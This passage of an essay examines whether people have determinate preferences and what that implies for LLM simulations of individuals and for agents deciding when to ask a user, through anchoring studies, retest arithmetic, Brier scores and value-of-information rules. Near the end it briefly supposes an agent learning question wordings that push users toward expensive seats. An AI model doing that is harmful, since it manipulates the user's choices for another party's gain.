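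Schwitzgebel takes his account of belief from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle held that to believe the ice is thin is to be ready to say so, to object when others deny it, to skate warily, to shudder and to warn people. Someone with most of these dispositions has the belief, someone with few lacks it, and someone with a mixture is in between, with no further fact to settle the matter. In a later paper, *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel recommends the approach because belief itself is "fuzzy" and continuous.

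His examples are beliefs about what is true, but the account extends naturally to being in favour of something. Suppose the woman would vote for the law and defend it against her brother, but would not sign a petition for it and feels sick when a film shows a doctor giving the injection. If somebody knew all this, and how she would act and feel in every other situation, it is hard to see what more they could learn by asking whether she is *really* in favour. The facts about her do not include a yes-or-no answer to that question.

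On this account, what she ticks on a form is only one disposition among many, so whether she ticks the same answer twice is weak evidence of whether she is in between. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but behave as if they assumed otherwise. Such people would probably give the same answer every time they were surveyed, yet by Schwitzgebel's standard they would still be in between.

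Rowbottom (2007), in *"In-Between Believing" and Degrees of Belief*, is not persuaded. He points out that Antonio's strong feelings may not match his beliefs, since people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of. A better test would be how Antonio bets. If his bets also changed with the situation, Rowbottom would say that Antonio's degree of belief is very sensitive to context, which requires no special in-between state. He also describes a prankster who skates warily on thin ice and shudders, but warns nobody because he hopes to see someone fall through. The prankster is certain that the ice is thin, even though he has only half of the dispositions that usually go with that belief.

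The prankster shows that mixed behaviour can hide a definite belief. But a hidden motive explains his behaviour, and nobody has suggested such a motive for Antonio, or for a woman filling in a form that her brother will never see. If Antonio's degree of belief changes with the context, he has one definite degree of belief in church and another at the office, but no single answer to whether God exists. Even Moore (2023), a critic of Schwitzgebel's theory, writes in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that the most natural response to such cases is to say that the person believes in some respects and not in others.

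The dispute matters little for predicting Antonio's answers. A model would have to capture which situations lead him to say yes and which lead him to say no, whether it represents these tendencies as parts of a mixed state or as changes in a number. The dispute matters more to someone who has to decide on his behalf, between one situation and the next, whether to call a priest.

### Steady answers built on an arbitrary number

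Consistency doesn't prove that a person had a definite wish. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products. Those whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

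In another experiment, 132 people stated how much money they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. The researchers first played the noise to everyone, then asked some people whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The first group then asked for an average of 40 cents, and the second for 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises. The gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds, even though many people had heard the noise several more times by then.

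The general level of a participant's prices came partly from a figure that the researchers had picked, but the prices were still orderly relative to one another. A model given the first few could have predicted the rest quite well, and a retest soon afterwards would probably have produced similar prices.

Ariely and colleagues think that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. If someone would pay anything from $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine, and the first offer is $25, her preferences don't determine whether she accepts. If she does accept, she treats the decision as a precedent and values a better wine at more than $25. When the researchers had people consider a different payment for each of three noises, the first figure had the most lasting effect. People who considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents asked for 45 cents to hear the third noise, while people who considered the same figures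 in reverse asked for 63. Ariely and colleagues conclude that orderly choices need not reveal true preferences, because people may only be remembering their earlier choices and sticking to them.

Later studies suggest that random numbers usually matter less than this. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), found very weak effects on the prices people put on ordinary goods and none on those they put on lotteries. Another study is well known for failing to repeat the result, but Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), argue that its data were entirely consistent with the original. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies reported. A broader review, *Fifty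 Years of Anchoring Effects*, found a large effect overall but a smaller or absent one when the starting number was random.

Even in the original experiment, the social security digits accounted for only about 10% to 27% of the variation in what students would pay, depending on the product. Much of the rest may reflect real differences in what they wanted. The experiments show that steady, orderly answers can have an arbitrary starting point, but not how often this happens outside a laboratory.

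They also suggest that some preferences are less arbitrary than the prices people put on them. In a version with longer noises and higher payments, participants ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by seconds or finding that the milk had gone off. The starting figure changed the price they asked but had no detectable effect on the ranking. The woman with the cancelled flight may likewise firmly prefer the ceremony to the dinner without having an exact figure for how much more it is worth to her. She would pay $20 more for the better flight but not $5,000 more. Between those sums, there may be a range of prices at which nothing about her determines whether she would take it.

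### Successful predictions

A correct prediction doesn't prove that there was a determinate answer. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many exceptions. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that accounts for many of those exceptions and allows for only 5% error. Both make money. Brown may insist that his pattern is the real one, but Jones can point to his winnings and to doing less work. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one of them right and the other wrong.

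Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on the woman's answers. Jones always predicts yes and is right 80% of the time. Brown has noticed that she tends to say no in weeks when she has visited her mother in hospital, and he is right 95% of the time. Jones thinks she favours the law and that her noes are lapses, while Brown thinks they are part of her view. Brown is clearly the better forecaster, but we can't tell from his record whether she supports the law and is upset by hospitals, or turns against the law when she sees what it would involve.

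Dennett contrasts his position with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs are real only if the pattern people notice in behaviour also exists, in a purer form, as structures in the brain. The visible pattern is then the hidden one plus noise. Achen explained unstable survey answers the same way, as stable attitudes that people report with error. This is often the right explanation for noisy data, but Dennett denies that it is the only possible one. Many small causes can together produce a regularity without any orderly process behind it. In Zaller and Feldman's theory, for example, a woman with many separate reasons, most of them favouring yes, will usually answer yes even if no verdict is stored in her head.

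Dennett thinks beliefs are real, because he counts a pattern as real if it lets people predict better than chance. By that standard, a simulation that predicts a woman's answers from her interview captures something real about her. This may be a tendency with exceptions, though, and accurate predictions cannot show that the exceptions are mistakes.

### Asking four times

Further answers from the same people could settle some of these questions. For example, they could distinguish between the two populations that both repeat 77% of their answers, one in which everyone gives their more likely answer 87% of the time and one in which 54% always give the same answer and 46% toss a coin. If yes and no are equally common, a third answer would not be enough, for the same reason that Converse's third interview was not.

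A fourth answer from each person would distinguish them. If a person says yes with probability *p*, she will give two yeses and two noes with probability 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², because the answers can come in six orders. For someone who leans 87 to 13, that is 8%. For someone who answers by tossing a coin, it is 37.5%, and if 46% of people do so, 17% of the whole population will split two to two. The middle column shows the intermediate case, in which 40% are certain and 60% lean 74 to 26.

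| Four answers | Everyone leans | Some certain, some lean | Some certain, some toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 57% | 58% | 60% |
| Three to one | 35% | 28% | 23% |
| Two to two | 8% | 13% | 17% |

The outer columns are the limits for any population with this rate of agreement. If *x* is *p*(1 − *p*) for each person, two of that person's answers differ with probability 2*x*, so *x* must average 0.115 when 23% of pairs differ. The share of two-to-two splits is six times the average of *x*². For a given average of *x*, that share is smallest when *x* is the same for everyone, and largest when each person either always gives the same answer (*x* = 0) or is equally likely to give either one (*x* = ¼).

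A share well outside the range of 8% to 17% would mean that the answers were not independent draws from a fixed propensity. The order of the answers is another check. If the draws are independent, a third of the people who split two to two should give one answer twice and then the other twice. If many more than a third do so, some probably changed their minds. A few hundred people would be enough to tell 8% from 17%. The kidney experiments repeated their scenarios often enough for this test, though memory could distort the result.

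The result would describe a population, not the woman. If her answers split two to two, she is more likely to be undecided, but people with a clear leaning also split evenly 8% of the time. The result also wouldn't explain why anyone is undecided. Vincent Sartori, who has strong feelings on both sides, could produce the same record as a man who has never thought about the subject, and either of them might reach a firm judgement if he had to vote on it. Some of the people who look certain might be repeating an arbitrary first answer.

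Repeating the question also cannot show whether a person's leaning is a stored opinion. One woman may have a stored opinion in favour of the law and misreport it 13% of the time. Another may have no stored opinion and decide afresh each time from whichever of her reasons comes to mind, with 87% of those reasons favouring yes. If researchers asked each woman four hundred times, the two records would look alike. Jenke and King define a preference as fixed, but they accept this. Citing the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, they call lasting dispositions and judgements formed when needed "observationally equivalent".

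Researchers can learn more by changing what people think about just before they answer, as in the Cold War experiment on communist reporters. A reminder of her father's illness should affect the woman's answer more if she makes up her mind afresh each time than if she has a stored opinion. But someone who believes in stored opinions can always say that the reminder distorted her report without changing her opinion, so such experiments can make one account more plausible but can't rule out the other.

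The difference still affects what a prediction gets right. Suppose a model predicts yes for both women on a day when both say no. The woman with a stored opinion still thinks yes, so the model is wrong about her answer but right about what she thinks. The other woman thinks no that day, so the model is wrong about both her answer and what she thinks.

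## What a simulation should report about an inconsistent person

When researchers rerun a simulation that predicted yes for the woman, it will usually predict yes again, whether or not she would repeat her own answer. Park and colleagues ran their simulations of 200 participants twice with identical settings, and compared the repeats with what the same people did two weeks apart:

| Share of answers repeated | Interview simulation | Interview and survey simulation | The people themselves |
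|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| Big Five ratings | 92% | 91% | 58% |
| Economic games | 89% | 87% | 53% |

If a simulation gives the same answer on every run, that is not evidence that the person has made up their mind. It is also not a fault if the model is meant to give its best guess. If a person has a 60% chance of saying yes, a simulation that always says yes will match them 60% of the time, while one that says yes on 60% of its runs will match them only 52% of the time.

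*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for simulated research, counts repeat agreement above the human level as "excess consistency". That criticism is fair when a simulated sample has to behave like a real one that researchers survey twice, but it shouldn't be applied to a prediction about one person.

How consistently a simulation answers also depends on the model. Park and colleagues' older GPT-4o simulations of 100 participants repeated only 79% of their answers, while the participants themselves repeated 81%. Although the two figures are close, the model may have changed its answers on different questions than the people did.

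Other researchers have found the same steadiness in simulations built from much less information. Jenke and King used Claude to create 1,500 synthetic respondents who matched their human respondents on characteristics such as age, income, party and 2024 vote. The synthetic respondents changed their answers far less often than the humans did, which Jenke and King took as a sign that few bots had got into their human sample. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 31 models by giving each one the same 30 profiles of real employees 20 times. On a standard measure of repeatability, 23 of the models matched or exceeded the published figure for people.

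Steffen Jahn and colleagues tested whether whole samples could give results that were repeatable but wrong. They ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human participants and with samples generated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The research centre's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), reports in *Consistently Wrong* that the human samples passed 87% of the checks of whether results repeated between waves. Artificial samples passed 59% when the model generated all the respondents at once, and 86% when it first invented a varied set of people and then expanded it. But the average agreement between artificial and human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every condition. These figures compare samples, so they don't show how well any individual's answers repeated.

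### Too little variety

Giving one best guess for each person also makes a simulated sample too uniform. Suppose a hundred people each have a 60% chance of saying yes. A survey would find about sixty yeses and forty noes, but a simulation that makes the best guess for each person would produce a hundred yeses.

On the GSS questions with ordered answers, the standard deviation of the answers was 0.87 times the human value for Park and colleagues' combined simulation, 0.70 times for the demographic simulation, and 0.85 times for a conventional machine-learning model trained on other participants' answers. So the combined simulation's answers were about as varied as one would expect from a good predictor that gives a single answer per person.

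The questions' reliability was 0.76, and its square root is also 0.87, so perfect predictions of people's true scores would happen to have the same spread as the simulation's. But the simulation's predictions correlated with people's answers at only 0.64, so some of the variation in its predictions must have come from mistakes about how people differed from one another.

Making simulated people more consistent can make them more alike. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes simulated people whose answers were much less reliable than real people's. When the researchers reduced the randomness until the answers were as reliable as real people's, the simulated members of each political party converged on that party's most common set of answers.

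A researcher who wants a realistic sample can ask the model for a distribution of answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models reproduced the spread of a group's answers much better when prompted for a distribution than when prompted for one answer. They were still far worse at predicting the individuals in the group.

### A probability for each answer

For an individual, the equivalent is a forecast that gives each possible answer a probability. Counting correct guesses can't reward such a forecast, since "60% yes" and "99% yes" both count as a guess of yes. The Brier score uses the probability itself. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability of yes and the actual answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better.

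If the woman says yes 60% of the time, different forecasts will cost:

| Forecast of yes | Cost if she says yes | Cost if she says no | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

No forecast can average less than 0.24. If *p* is her probability of saying yes and *q* is the forecast, the average cost is:

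*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns, and statisticians call such a scoring rule strictly proper. Researchers can also tell a model about the rule in advance, as one prompt in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) does.

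The first term is the part of the expected Brier score that comes from the woman's own inconsistency. It equals half the chance that two of her answers differ. A retest gives only a range for the best attainable accuracy, but it gives a single figure for the best attainable Brier score if the two answers are independent draws from the same propensities. People changed about 12% of their answers to the two-answer questions in the Stanford study, so the lowest attainable average Brier score there is about 0.06. The minimum is the same whether everyone wavers a little or a few people answer at random, so it is about 0.115 for both populations that repeat 77% of their answers.

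Park and colleagues asked their simulations of 200 participants for the probability of each answer to the GSS questions. They report a Brier skill score, which is the proportion by which the forecasts reduced the Brier score compared with using the whole sample's answers as the forecast for everyone. The demographic simulation scored 0.03, the interview simulation 0.21 and the combined simulation 0.28.

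A forecaster can't expect a skill score of 1 when people answer inconsistently. On the question about doctors and dying patients, about 71% of respondents to the 2024 GSS said yes. Forecasting 71% for everyone gives an average squared error of about 0.21. If 10% of answers change on a retest, even the best possible forecaster would have an average squared error of 0.05, which is a skill score of about 0.76.

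The forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning that answers the model gave a 70% chance came up about 70% of the time. The demographic simulation's forecasts were well calibrated too, though they contained almost no information about individuals. Forecasting 71% for everyone is perfectly calibrated if 71% of people say yes. The interviews and survey answers improved the forecasts by helping the model tell people apart.

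Other forecasts have done worse. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a rating scale and write no text. The models received eleven facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, such as age, education and position, and forecast their answers to 68 questions about work. The researchers scored the forecasts with a measure related to the Brier score, which penalises probability placed on a wrong answer less if that answer is close to the person's actual one. All 14 models scored between 6% and 55% worse than a forecast that gave everybody the answer frequencies of other respondents.

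Part of the problem was that the eleven facts did little to help predict answers. A statistical model trained on 163 other employees' answers could use the same facts to improve on the frequencies by only 1%. Park and colleagues' interview and combined simulations had much more information about each person.

Running an ordinary language model many times and counting its answers is no substitute for asking it for probabilities. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried this with the earlier audit's 20 runs per employee. The forecasts were 41% to 104% worse than those based on how often other respondents gave each answer, mostly because they were far too narrow. Their uncertainty was typically equivalent to a choice among about 1.4 equally likely answers, compared with 3.9 for the forecasts based on other respondents. For every model, pooling its answers for all the employees gave a better forecast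 of each person than using only the 20 runs for that person.

### Two meanings of 60%

A forecast of 60% can be right for two different reasons. Suppose the model gives this forecast for each of a hundred people. Sixty of them might firmly favour the law and forty firmly oppose it, with the model unable to distinguish the two groups. Or all of them might waver, each saying yes three times in five. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both cases and have the same Brier score. Better information about each person could reduce that score to zero in the first case but could not reduce it at all in the second.

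So far there is no good evidence that models state more uncertainty about the answers a person will change. Park and colleagues scored the forecasts against what people answered, which is a different test. They found that the combined simulation was most accurate on the questions where people's opinions are most stable over the years, matching 74.7% of answers in the most stable third of questions and 67.5% to 68.8% in the other two thirds. This result compares accuracy across questions, so it doesn't show whether the simulation is less confident about the answers a particular person will change.

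The simulation must also have been more accurate on answers that people later repeated than on those they changed. It matched 72.8% of first answers and 70.7% of second answers, and people changed 20.5% of their answers. Since a prediction can match at most one of two different answers, the simulation must have matched at least 77% of the repeated answers and at most 55% of the first answers that people later changed. Much of this gap follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the model could predict which answers people would change.

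The Stanford data could settle the question, because they include both forecasts and retests for the same 200 people. If the forecasts reflect how likely each person is to give each answer, then about 48% of yes/no answers with a 60% forecast should change on the retest, and about 18% of those with a 90% forecast. If people have firm views and the forecasts are uncertain only because the model lacks information about them, answers with 60% forecasts should change no more often than the others. The test would have to compare answers to the same question, since some questions produce more changes for everybody.

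A simulation could also give two forecasts: the probability that the woman will say yes, and the probability that she will give the same answer in two weeks. For a person with firm but unknown views, the forecasts might be 60% and nearly 100%. For someone who wavers, they would be 60% and 52%. Researchers can apply the Brier score to the second forecast too, by checking whether she repeated her answer.

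### When to ask

For the agent with the cancelled flight, the second forecast would help show whether the passenger has a settled wish. But the agent also needs to know how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that it puts the chance that she would want the expensive seat at 60%, that the wrong flight would be as bad for her as losing $300, and that a phone call in the night would be as bad as losing $20. If the agent books the expensive seat without asking, the expected loss is 40% of $300, or $120. If it calls her and she knows what she wants, the loss is $20, so it should call. If it were 98% sure, the expected loss from booking without asking would be only $6, and it should let her sleep.

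*Value of Information* (2026) turns this reasoning into a general rule, using an idea from 1960s decision theory. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much the answer would improve its decision on average, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a positive net value.

A fixed confidence threshold is simpler but doesn't account for the stakes. The system in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) fills in a survey answer for a participant when the model's confidence exceeds 75%, and otherwise leaves the question to the participant. This may be reasonable for a questionnaire, but an agent using the same rule for the flight would book without calling when it was 80% sure, accepting an expected loss of $60 to avoid one of $20. Even on a questionnaire, a person who gives one answer 75% of the time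 will change their answer on more than a third of retests.

The agent can sometimes avoid choosing between guessing and calling. If the airline allows free cancellation until noon, it can book the seat that gets her to the ceremony and ask her at breakfast. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which an assistant reasons about how useful an answer would be before asking for it. When users could easily correct the assistant after it had acted, the method accounted for the fact that asking first was not always efficient. Ordinary reasoning agents did not adapt in this way, and they asked fewer questions as the researchers raised the agents' reasoning effort. This is worrying in an agent that has to predict wishes, because more reasoning gives it no new facts about the user.

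If the agent can't reach her and can't undo the booking, it can book the more likely choice. She may also have left a standing instruction, such as never to spend more than $500 without her approval. Such an instruction can overrule even a confident forecast of what she would like, because it limits what the agent may do. Under the framework in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no information value if the answer wouldn't change the agent's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of its later actions. Calling her might therefore be worthwhile even if it didn't change the forecast, because she can approve the fare.

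The agent's question should depend on why it is uncertain. *Vision* (2026), a paper about assistants that act without waiting for a request, uses window blinds as an example. If the assistant knows only what most people prefer, it might ask whether the user usually wants the blinds closed when the sun reaches the desk. If it knows the user's habits but not the current situation, it might ask whether the user is working on the screen right now. If a sensor is briefly unreliable, the assistant may do better to wait for another reading than to interrupt. In the flight example, the first kind of question would be whether she generally puts family events before money, and the second would be whether something has changed since she booked.

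The formal rule in *Value of Information* treats the user's intent as a hidden fact that an answer helps to reveal. But an inconsistent person's answer may be wrong, particularly at three in the morning. If she has a settled preference but misreports it 13% of the time, the expected cost of calling her is $59 ($20 for the call plus 13% of the $300 cost of a mistake), which is still better than guessing. If she would be wrong 40% of the time when half asleep, her answer would be no more reliable than the forecast, and the call would be wasted.

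*Vision* allows that a user may have no fixed preference between two actions, or may find several alternatives equally acceptable. If that is true of her, neither flight is wrong, and the $300 loss from choosing the wrong one may not exist. If she would be equally content with both, the agent can book the cheap seat and let her sleep, but if she is torn, she may care a great deal about making the decision herself.

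### Questions that create preferences

Asking may create the preference that the agent is trying to discover. If preferences are constructed, as Slovic argues, which flight the woman ends up on may depend on whether the agent asks which one she wants or how much extra she would pay. The agent would then be acting on a wish it helped to produce, and a system with a reason to sell expensive seats could learn which wording sells them.

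Predicting her answer does not avoid this problem, because the agent still has to choose how the question is worded, and she never sees that wording. Acting without a forecast would also impose a choice on her. Even if she forms the preference on the phone, she forms it herself, with the fares and arrival times in front of her, and she can object to how the agent put the question.

The reply is strongest when the agent puts the choice fairly, for example by mentioning the fares and what she would miss in the same question. If the stakes justify a longer conversation, the agent can ask for her choice and the most she would pay, and point out any conflict between the two. She may then resolve the conflict or say she doesn't mind it.

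The agent should also be careful about what it infers from her reply. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, people treated an early and partly arbitrary decision as a precedent for later ones. An agent that stored "pays triple for family events" after one call in the night would be setting such a precedent on her behalf, and its later predictions might look accurate only because she had got used to the bookings it made.
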